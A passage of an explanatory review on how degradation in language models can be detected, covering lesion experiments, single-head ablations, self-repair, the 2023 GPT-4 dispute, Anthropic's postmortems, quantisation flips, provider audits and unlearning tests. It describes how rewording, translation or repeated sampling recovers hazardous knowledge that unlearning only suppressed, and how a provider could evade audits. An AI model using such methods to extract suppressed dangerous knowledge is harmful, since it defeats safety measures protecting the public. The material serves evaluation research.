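Across the 2,528 lesions, the damaged models produced 112,426 outputs by describing scenes, repeating phrases and answering questions about words and sentences. Roll and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score the outputs with the Text Aphasia Battery. This is a checklist of 21 symptoms, each marked present or absent, including missing function words, invented words, drifting off the topic and endless repetition. The team had previously checked this scoring against human experts on 561 texts.

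Lesions to a layer's attention and feed-forward parts caused symptoms at similar rates. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after attention lesions and in 59.4% after feed-forward lesions, with averages of 1.35 and 1.45 symptoms per response. The difference is small given that feed-forward matrices are usually several times larger than attention matrices, so a lesion of the same severity removes many more weights from them.

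The mix of symptoms also differed. Feed-forward lesions led to more responses that were unclear, formulaic or off topic, while attention lesions disproportionately harmed fluency and caused symptoms that the battery classes as phonological, such as repeated attempts at a word. The same overall contrast appeared in all five models and for 18 of the 20 prompts, so it is probably real, but it is small. The largest shift that Roll and colleagues list for a single symptom is 2.2 percentage points, which is only visible over thousands of responses, so someone with a few dozen answers from one damaged model could not use it to tell which part was missing.

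The position of a lesion mattered more. Lesions in the earliest layers were the most likely to cause missing function words and oversimplified sentences, while halting speech and false starts were most common with lesions about 60% of the way through the model. Beyond about 70%, lesions had almost no effect on any symptom. Two lesions can therefore delete the same number of weights, yet one can cause an obvious breakdown and the other no visible change.

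Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, lowered the number of symptoms by 81% but barely changed their relative frequency. Part of this difference may have existed before the models were lesioned. Roll and colleagues always took the most probable next token and did not penalise repetition. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, under these settings, models without instruction tuning fall into loops even when they are intact.

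Larger models showed fewer symptoms when damaged. At 7 billion weights, lesions to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and lesions to pairs of components had little effect. Damaging several layers at once did cause symptoms, but the effect varied greatly by component. With a quarter of the weights deleted, gate lesions caused endless repetition in 41% of responses and key lesions in 2%. Roll and colleagues ran too few such tests on larger models to show how quickly symptoms diminish as models grow.

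### Do damaged models develop human syndromes?

If particular lesions caused recognisable syndromes, an evaluator could work back from the syndrome to the lesion. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report some evidence of such a link. They studied OLMoE, whose layers each contain 64 alternative feed-forward blocks called experts, and OLMo, a comparable model without experts.

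The researchers first trained copies of each model on transcripts of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and recorded which experts or feed-forward neurons contributed most to learning each kind of speech. They then damaged the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% of these units. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 of 1,024 experts. Finally, they gave the damaged models a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored out of 100, where a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia.

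Within a series of lesions, scores fell steadily as the number of damaged units grew. But the same number of damaged units lowered the score by different amounts depending on how Wang and colleagues had chosen them. Damaging random units lowered scores much less than damaging targeted ones. In OLMoE, damaging the Wernicke units lowered the score faster than damaging the Broca units, while in OLMo both ended up at similar levels. The clinical cut-off also means little here. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a fall of just over one point was enough for a diagnosis.

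Wang and colleagues also claim that damaging each set of units produced the matching type of aphasia, but their evidence for this is weaker. The overall score is the sum of four subtests, so it cannot show which kind of impairment a model has. Their examples of damaged speech are all answers to the question "How are you today?" With its Broca units damaged, OLMoE answered "Yes", which many other kinds of damage could also produce.

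Roll and colleagues made a more demanding comparison by scoring 6,000 texts from people, five-sixths of them from people with aphasia, for the same symptoms as the model outputs:

| Symptom | Human texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

In a smaller set of texts that human experts annotated, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues accept that some lesions resemble some types of aphasia more than others. But the closest type can still be a poor match, which is a good reason not to diagnose a model's damage from a clinical label.

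Even a convincing match would not identify the lesion. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* introduces CLAMP, a method that searches for lesions with a chosen effect. CLAMP silences, one at a time, the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. After each, a classifier estimates how likely the model's answer is to come from someone with the target type of aphasia. CLAMP ranks the heads by this estimate, silences the highest-ranking ones together until the estimate exceeds 50%, and then restores every head that did not need to be silenced.

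The search reached its target in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. Six methods that used statistics from patients' transcripts instead of the classifier reached the target in between 2 and 10 combinations. Human experts agreed with the classifier on about 90% of the damaged models' answers, so the success is not just an artifact of the classifier. But it shows only that some lesion can make a model sound like a person with Broca's aphasia, and a model that sounds this way could have quite different damage. The search picked its lesion from a vast number of possible combinations, and the lesions for different types of aphasia shared many heads.

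Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, looked at which test items a damaged model fails. They asked LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, to name 175 pictures that 88 patients with aphasia had also named. They damaged the model by adding random noise to the weights of 10% to 100% of the units in one layer. The mildest noise lowered the share of correct names by about 5 to 10 percentage points. The most severe noise left 10 to 25% correct, and most of the remaining responses were invented words or no answer.

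A model could reproduce a patient's proportions of errors exactly while failing on unrelated pictures, so Yang and colleagues compared the pictures one by one. For six of eight types of response, the model's rates across pictures correlated with the patients' rates (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.50). The two exceptions were real words that sound like the correct word and invented words that do not. The researchers had predicted both, because LLaVA has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. The pattern of errors across items thus contains information about how a system works that the total score leaves out. But even at a correlation of 0.50, the patients' results account for only about a quarter of the variation between pictures in the model's results.

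### One attention head can be enough

The averages that Roll and colleagues report could hide a few disastrous lesions. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such lesions by setting the output of attention heads to zero, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads.

Testing every head separately would take 1,024 evaluations, so they silenced random sets of heads, usually 100 or 200 sets in all, and used regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the losses. This works if only a few heads matter for a task and their effects roughly add up. The table shows how many points Llama 3.1 8B scored on three tests as they silenced more of the heads that this method had ranked highest for each:

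| Heads silenced | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | Rhyming | Hazardous biology (WMDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5 | 65.5 | 72.5 |
| 1 | 50.4 | 46.9 | 72.5 |
| 2 | 47.8 | 37.2 | 72.4 |
| 3 | 44.7 | 33.6 | 72.4 |
| 4 | 38.9 | 28.3 | 72.5 |
| 5 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 72.0 |

Silencing one attention head lowered this model's maths score by 28 points, while silencing five heads lowered its biology score by half a point. Silencing all five maths heads lowered the average of four general benchmarks by only 1.1 points. Silencing five heads picked at random lowered the maths score by about 6 points and every other score by at most 3. Bair and colleagues could not find any small set of heads on which the model's score for hazardous biology depended.

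They also found what they call universal heads, which affect many tasks at once. Silencing just one of them can be catastrophic. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, where L1H29 means head 29 in layer 1, counting from zero:

| Test | Intact | Without L0H31 | Without L1H29 | Without L1H31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 78.5 | 69.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic | 85.3 | 82.7 | 0 | 0 |
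| Coding (MBPP) | 58.4 | 32.8 | 0 | 44.8 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 68.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 68.0 | 63.6 | 23.2 | 67.8 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

The way models fail when such heads are silenced suggests that L1H31 does not hold the model's arithmetic, even though the last column shows that silencing it abolishes arithmetic and leaves academic knowledge intact. Without L1H29, the model rated every option of a multiple-choice question as extremely improbable. It often repeated a single sentence when working on a maths problem, and it answered every MBPP task with the same function for recognising prime numbers. On HumanEval it printed strings of punctuation. Bair and colleagues conclude that universal heads support coherent output in general. A model that cannot produce a coherent answer scores zero in arithmetic whether or not it can still work out the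 sum.

The results in Llama 3.2 3B amount to a double dissociation. Silencing the five maths heads lowered the score on the maths problems from 65.7 to 24.8, but lowered MMLU only from 60.4 to 59.2. Silencing a different head, L0H14, lowered MMLU to 23.7, but lowered the maths score only to 64.4. By the traditional reasoning, the model has one module for mathematics and another for academic knowledge.

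Other tests make the second half of that conclusion doubtful. Silencing L0H14 did not lower the score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Evaluation software usually scores ARC by the probability of each answer's wording, whereas MMLU and WMDP ask for a letter. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head helps the model answer with a letter rather than recall the knowledge being tested, and the results fit that explanation.

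Disabling the same head also lowered the model's score on hazardous biology from 64.5 to 23.4, which is no better than guessing. Yet this was only one of 672 heads, and the model probably still held most of its knowledge of biology. A fall to chance on WMDP, which unlearning methods aim for, can therefore result from damage to a single important head. In this case, unlike Zephyr's, the MMLU score fell too, which would have alerted an evaluator.

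Bair and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Roll and colleagues, who lesioned some of the same models. In Llama 3.2 1B, silencing a single attention head, L1H29, lowered the arithmetic score from 51.7 to 0.2. Both teams found that early layers matter most, but Roll and colleagues averaged over lesions in every layer, while Bair and colleagues searched for the most harmful lesions.

The size of a score drop corresponds only loosely to the amount of damage. When researchers gradually enlarge a single lesion, the score usually falls gradually too. But the ratio of damage to score drop varies between lesions, because the location of the damage, the model's size and training, and the test format can all matter more than the number of deleted weights. Researchers therefore cannot work out how much of a model is missing from the score drop alone.

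### Why damage can stay invisible

Deleting part of a model may leave its score on a task unchanged because that part did nothing for the task, or because the rest of the model makes up for the loss, which researchers call *self-repair*. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) review the earlier findings in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

A well-known case involves GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". When researchers disabled the attention heads that supply the name, backup heads partly compensated, and heads that normally make the name less likely had less effect.

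McGrath and colleagues later observed whole layers of Chinchilla 7B compensating for the loss of others, which they called the Hydra effect. In the most systematic study, Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to normalisation. A model rescales its activations to a standard size before it produces an answer, so if one large contribution disappears, the others count for more. They traced another part to a few neurons in late layers, and concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

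Ahmad and colleagues argue that a model's apparent compensation for damage exists before anyone damages it. In an invented example, one component adds 3 nats to the lead of the right answer over the wrong one, and a second component responds to the first by subtracting 1, which leaves a lead of 2. If someone deletes the first component, the second has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting. The lead falls by 2 nats instead of 3, which looks like repair of a third of the damage even though nothing new has switched on. They call components like the second one *counterweights*.

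Deleting a component shows only how a model behaves before and after the damage, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the disturbance gradually. They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and measured how strongly each model favoured the correct verdict. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of this preference.

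They describe any interference with a core neuron as a dose, λ. Let m be the average of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the present one. A dose of λ sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4. A dose of +1 gives 6, the normal value. A dose of 0 gives 4, which favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 gives 2, the value for the false statement.

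Deleting the neuron sets it to 0, which on this scale is a dose of −2. This makes the neuron indicate falsehood more strongly than a false statement would, rather than just removing the evidence that the statement is true. For the false partner, the same deletion is a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct verdict. The size of the dose also varies between pairs of statements. A drop in score after deletion therefore averages over disturbances of different strengths and even opposite directions, none of which the experimenter chose.

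The researchers then measured how much other neurons and components contributed to the correct verdict at different doses. They found that the contribution E of such a component roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is what the component contributes when the core favours neither verdict, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. The component is a counterweight if γ is negative and a *relay*, which passes on the core's signal, if γ is positive.

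For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral 7B, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398. In the intact model, where λ is +1, the neuron contributes −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.79 nats, which counts against the correct verdict. Its contribution is −0.39 when λ is 0, and −0.393 + 0.398, or almost zero, when λ is −1. The contribution therefore shrinks linearly as the core's signal is weakened and then reversed. If the neuron were a backup that switched on only after enough damage, its contribution would stay level at first and then jump.

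Of 81 components that could receive the core's signal, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. A component qualified if its slope γ was reliably different from zero, even if a straight line fitted badly, so this count is weaker evidence than it sounds. Better evidence comes from doses left out when fitting the lines, where the lines predicted the results with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Slightly curved lines did even better, so the exact form of the law is uncertain, but a gradual response fits the data much better than a sudden switch.

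It is less certain that this explains self-repair in general. Counterweights are probably a common cause, but not the only one. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false verdicts at a single token, and chose components whose output relates to words for truth and falsehood. They also tested ten heads in GPT-2 Small on the task with the names, and seven followed the law, all as counterweights. In their main experiments, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. But those experiments swapped the core's signal instead of deleting it, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation can matter more after a deletion.

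When a component is deleted, other parts of the model stop counteracting it, so the drop in score reflects the component's contribution minus the counteraction that was lost. A small drop can therefore mean that the component contributed little, or that it contributed a lot but other parts cancelled most of it. This makes the drop an unreliable measure of the component's importance, but it is still the right measure for a user who only wants to know how much worse the answers have become.

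Counting right answers hides even more of the loss. When Ahmad and colleagues set the core neuron of Llama-3-8B to its value for the opposite statement, the model's preference for the correct verdict, summed over both statements in a pair, fell by more than half, from 7.78 to 3.67 nats. On average, the model still favoured the correct verdict for both true and false statements, so an accuracy score would miss most of this loss.

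Lesions that seem harmless separately may also do harm together. In models with two core neurons, weakly disturbing both changed the counterweights by more than the sum of the two separate effects, because an undisturbed core neuron still carries part of the signal. Roll and colleagues' 7B model may be another example. It showed no symptoms after lesions to one layer and obvious symptoms after lesions to several, though the total damage was also greater. A model whose score holds up after one fault may therefore have less protection against the next.

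## Can degradation in a deployed model be recognised from its answers?

Researchers running a lesion experiment know what they damaged, but people who use a model through a company's website or programming interface (API) usually don't know whether anything has changed. The company can alter the model, the software around it or the hardware it runs on, and users see only the answers.

### The dispute over GPT-4

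In the first half of 2023, many users came to believe that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The paper compared the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered, on tasks that included saying whether a number was prime. The March version correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes and the June version only 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

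Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, although neither can tell the difference. They tested both versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default answer had changed.

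Chen and colleagues published a revised version in October with 500 composite numbers added. The shares of correct answers for GPT-4 follow from the breakdown they give:

| Numbers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

A model that always answered "composite" would score about the same as the June version's 51.1%. The March version did better than a fixed answer would, which does not fit the claim that it was only guessing. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded all numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version apparently recognised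 many composites with small factors but called those without them prime.

The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. Chen and colleagues told the model to think step by step, and the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote 3.9, about the length of "[No]". When they left out the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point gap depended on the March version writing out its reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model only appeared to reason, because it listed the possible factors and then declared that none divided the number, without doing the divisions. But the instruction raised the March version's score by 24 points, so writing out the steps must have helped somehow. To find out whether the June version still had this ability, evaluators would have to get it to write out its steps and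 then score it again.

Chen and colleagues also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% on 50 problems. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the June version had started adding text around the code, and that the test counted this as failure without checking whether the code was correct. The scoring rule can greatly affect the result. When Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, the score for the same output on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

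Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that capabilities should stay much the same between versions, because models acquire them in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, whereas the fine-tuning that companies do regularly mostly changes behaviour. This is reasonable, but fine-tuning can also do damage, and their finding no evidence of lost capability doesn't show that none was lost. Chen and colleagues' revised version contains a second maths task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range, on which GPT-4's score fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. A bias towards "composite" can't explain that fall, though a habit of skipping the working might. The June version did much better than the March version on questions that required combining several facts.

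The 2023 data show that GPT-4's answers changed and that some users had reason to complain, but not that the model had lost capability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a user whose prompts stop working may not notice the difference between changed behaviour and lost capability.

### Faults that the evaluations missed

In August 2025, users began to complain about Claude, Anthropic's family of models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that ran the models.

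The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

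On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to assign high probability to some tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

The third fault arose in the step where the software picks the next token at random from the most probable ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, so the most probable token could be missing. Anthropic confirmed the problem for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The problem appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests the chip was handling together and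 whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic does not say what share of requests was affected by this fault or by the stray characters.

Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

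An average score can easily miss this kind of fault. Suppose a model normally succeeds at 80% of tasks, and a fault lowers this to 70% for 16% of requests. The average falls by 1.6 points, which is close to the sampling error of a test with 1,000 questions. If the fault affected only 0.8% of requests, the average would fall by less than a tenth of a point. A test that bypasses the faulty router would miss the fault entirely. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

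None of these three faults is known to have altered the models' weights. Each was in the system running the model, and repairing that system was enough to restore the lost capability. Checking answers for strange characters would have been a better test for the second fault than any benchmark, and Anthropic has since added such a check.

### Worse answers from an unchanged model

In the spring of 2026, users again suspected that Claude had become weaker. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, blames three changes to its products:

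- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program seem frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program should have done this once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness and repetition. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
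- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic says the API and the systems that run the models were unaffected, so a programmer who used the same model through the API would not have had these problems. In terms of the earlier formula, only the way of asking changed, not the capability.

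Anthropic also missed some of this in its tests. It had tested the length instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline. During the investigation, it removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not name the evaluation or say whether the 3% means percentage points. When many evaluations are run, one score may drop by chance, but this is less likely when it drops for both models. We also can't infer from one evaluation how much worse the answers were for users, who were also affected by the other two changes.

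Both accounts come from Anthropic, which had access to logs and servers that outsiders lacked but also had an interest in denying that it had deliberately weakened its models, as it did both times. The dates and technical detail make the accounts more credible, although outsiders can check only part of them. In 2026, for example, someone who had saved a set of test prompts could have run them through both Claude Code and the API. Worse results only in Claude Code would have suggested that the fault was in that product. The same comparison would have been less useful in 2025, because the faults also affected the API.

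### Equal scores with different answers

A model can also change without any change in its score. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied models compressed by quantisation. They counted *flips*, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are some of their results on MMLU, with the names of the compression methods in brackets:

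| Model | Compression | Original score | Change in points | Flips | Flips plus changes between wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13b chat | 8-bit (GPTQ) | 53.5% | +0.07 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama2-13b chat | 4-bit (AWQ) | 53.5% | −0.15 | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| Llama2-70b chat | 4-bit (BnB) | 63.2% | −0.78 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Yi-6b chat | 8-bit (BnB) | 63.0% | 0.00 | 3.6% | 5.2% |

Compression corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, as the second row of the table shows. On 10,000 such questions, the original model would get about 5,350 right and 4,650 wrong. Compression would change 6.0% of the right answers, or about 325. It would also change 14.6% of the wrong answers, or about 680, and a little under half of these would happen to become right. The model would therefore lose about 325 right answers and gain about 310.

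Wrong answers change more often because the model is less confident in them. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between the model's top two options. For this model, the gap averaged 0.72 when the answer was right and 0.44 when it was wrong. Compression changes all the probabilities slightly, which is only enough to reverse a narrow lead. If a wrong answer changed to one of the other three options at random, it would become right a third of the time. The actual share is higher because the correct option is often the model's second most probable option.

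The number of flips does not measure how many facts a model has lost, because when two options are almost tied, a small disturbance can change the answer without changing much of what the model knows. Dutta and colleagues argue that flips still matter, because a compressed model is supposed to imitate the original and because models with many flips write worse text. They support the second claim with results from MT-Bench, a conversation test on which GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10. All six compressed versions of Llama2-70b chat scored below the original's 7.43, and the 4-bit versions scored between 6.80 and 7.02.

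This evidence is weaker than it looks. One of the six versions, an 8-bit one, had flips on only 0.26% of MMLU questions but still scored 7.23, so a fall of 0.2 may be noise in the grading. Two compressed versions of the 13b model scored about 0.3 higher than their original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise. They also read the 70b model's answers and found more errors and more ignored instructions after compression, but they acknowledge that this reading was subjective.

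Singh later confirmed the pattern on a larger scale, collecting 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same task. The median comparison had 12.0% of answers flipped, while the median change in score was 2.2 points. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had flipped in 128 of these. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, compression changed 17% of the answers from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. More recent compression by a specialist vendor had much smaller effects, with a median of 4.8% of answers flipped and a median score change of 0.9 points, but the flips were still about five times the change in score.

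*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that Blagojevich and Sunderland first measured how many answers change without compression, when the only difference is the software, a restart or how requests are grouped. They then attributed only the changes beyond that number to compression.

Whether flips or accuracy is the better measure depends on the question. Flips should be counted when a compressed model needs to give exactly the same answers as the original. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a company that stores answers for reuse. To find out whether capability was lost, evaluators should look at the balance of the flips, as in the paired test of Kübler and colleagues.

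Flips also determine how large a test must be to show that nothing important was lost. If d is the share of answers that flip and m is the largest loss that someone would accept, Singh's formula for the number of questions comes to about

n = 6.2 · d/m²

On MMLU, where 14% of answers typically flip, a test needs about 2,160 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point difference between two models whose true accuracies are equal. Ruling out a 1-point difference takes four times as many. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would count. He calls the claims unproven but does not say that any are false.

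### Does a service run the model it claims to run?

Many companies sell access to openly available models such as Meta's Llama, and a company could save money by secretly serving a compressed version or a smaller model. Because the original weights are public, an auditor can run them and compare their answers with the company's.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. In the main task, the model continues 25 short passages from Wikipedia. The test checks only whether both sets of continuations could have come from the same source, not whether they are any good.

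To do so, it counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 12, and one answer from each matches at 10. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the distance between the sources is

12 + 12 − 2 · 10 = 4

If the sources were identical, the distance would be close to zero. To test whether a distance of 4 could arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the distance. If shuffled sets rarely give a distance as large as 4, the sources probably differ.

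In simulations, the test detected compression and hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services run by nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. To avoid penalising ordinary rounding, they counted a service as failing only if it differed from both the full-precision model and a standard 16-bit version. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says no provider saw the results before publication.

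In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of test on smaller models and detected 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues' median was higher, perhaps partly because it also covers watermarks and stronger compression. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the text of compressed models from that of the originals, but these were right about half the time, no better than chance. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them. A dishonest company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

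The test detects improvements as well as losses, so even a reliable detection does not mean that the service's model is worse. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model briefly on code and could then detect a difference in how it continued Wikipedia passages. With enough samples, a test can also detect differences too small to matter. *AgentProv* (2026) makes this point about its own version of the test, which compares the tools that AI agents choose.

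The distance doesn't measure lost capability either. Gao and colleagues compared it with the difference in accuracy on a set of programming problems, across pairs of services and reference models. It accounted for about 39% of the variation in that difference. In one pair, the distance was large because one model wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense, but the difference in accuracy was small because both solved fewer than 10% of the problems.

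Honest companies also run the same model in different ways. They choose their own system prompts, penalties for repetition and *temperature*, which sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to allow for this. The auditor uses the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is, compared with what that model would be expected to produce:

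z = (actual surprise − expected surprise)/standard deviation

The auditor first finds the temperature at which the z values average zero, which accounts for any shift that affects all the answers, and then counts the answers whose z values are still above 3. A service fails if it has more such answers than the claimed model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

With 200 requests per audit, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of the answers secretly came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The test of Gao and colleagues, once recalibrated for the same range of legitimate configurations, never detected the substitution in the cases tried. Neither did the *rank-based uniformity test*, which checks where an answer from the service ranks among about 100 from a trusted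 copy (*DiFR*, 2025). An auditor who allows for all legitimate configurations will therefore miss more dishonest services.

When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* caught it 69% of the time with answers from one provider, but never with answers from the developer's own platform. Because the method is designed to remove shifts that affect every answer, it may also miss a fault that makes every answer slightly worse. To find out whether capability was lost, an auditor would still have to give both models tasks with known answers and compare the results question by question.

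## Can answers alone tell removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge?

A model that has lost a fact and a model that suppresses it can give the same answers to one set of questions. Rewording the questions should help distinguish them, because a model that has only learned to withhold the fact under certain wordings may still give it under others, whereas a model that no longer holds the fact should fail under any wording. Researchers can test for this using only the model's outputs and their probabilities, without inspecting its activations or training it further.

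### Asking in other ways

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B after unlearning with RMU or the older method LLMU. They reworded the benchmark questions, translated them, or preceded them with five answered questions from another subject. In the most striking case, LLMU had lowered Llama's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 46.6% to 1.0%, and translating the questions into Farsi raised it to 17.8%.

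That is still below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model had to write out its answers and a missing answer counted as wrong. Of the questions it did answer, it got 51.4% right in English and 46.8% in Farsi, about the same as before unlearning. These figures imply it answered only about 2% of the questions in English and 38% in Farsi. Unless the model answered only the easy questions, LLMU had mostly stopped it from answering rather than removing its knowledge, and the translation partly undid this.

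The RMU version of Zephyr, which Li and colleagues had released, behaved differently. Translating the biology questions into Hindi doubled its score from 14.6% to 29.3% because it answered more of them, but the share of its answers that were right fell from 39.1% to 32.1%. This is much weaker evidence of surviving knowledge. Doshi and Stickland also did not compare it with a model that had never been taught the material, so they could not show how such a model would score on the translated questions. And they reported the best result from many rewordings, which favours rewordings that scored well by chance.

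Rewording a question can bring out knowledge that seemed lost because unlearning methods train on particular texts. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls it "form-dependent bias" when a model loses knowledge in the wording used for unlearning but keeps it in other wordings. Similarly, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that unlearning looked much more effective when the researchers unlearned the same question-and-answer pairs they used for testing than when they unlearned the facts as plain sentences.

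A stricter scoring method counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every wording. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) did this with paraphrases and with unrelated questions placed before the real one. Measured accuracy on the forget set rose by up to 43% for unlearned models, but it also rose by 31% for the original model, which had not undergone unlearning. Giving any model more attempts raises its score. If a never-taught model has an independent 5% chance of guessing the answer on each of ten wordings, it will get at least one right 40% of the time. The reference therefore needs the same number of attempts.

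Asking the same question repeatedly can also expose suppressed knowledge. According to *Leak@k* (2025), most evaluations of unlearning always take the model's most probable next token. If the right answer begins with a token with a 2% probability, this procedure will never produce it, but sampling 100 answers gives an 87% chance of seeing that token at least once. *Leak@k* also shows that the rest of a sensitive answer can become much more probable once its first token appears. An evaluator who can read probabilities directly doesn't need to sample, but still needs to know how probable the answer would be for a model that was never taught it.

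### An experiment with invented facts

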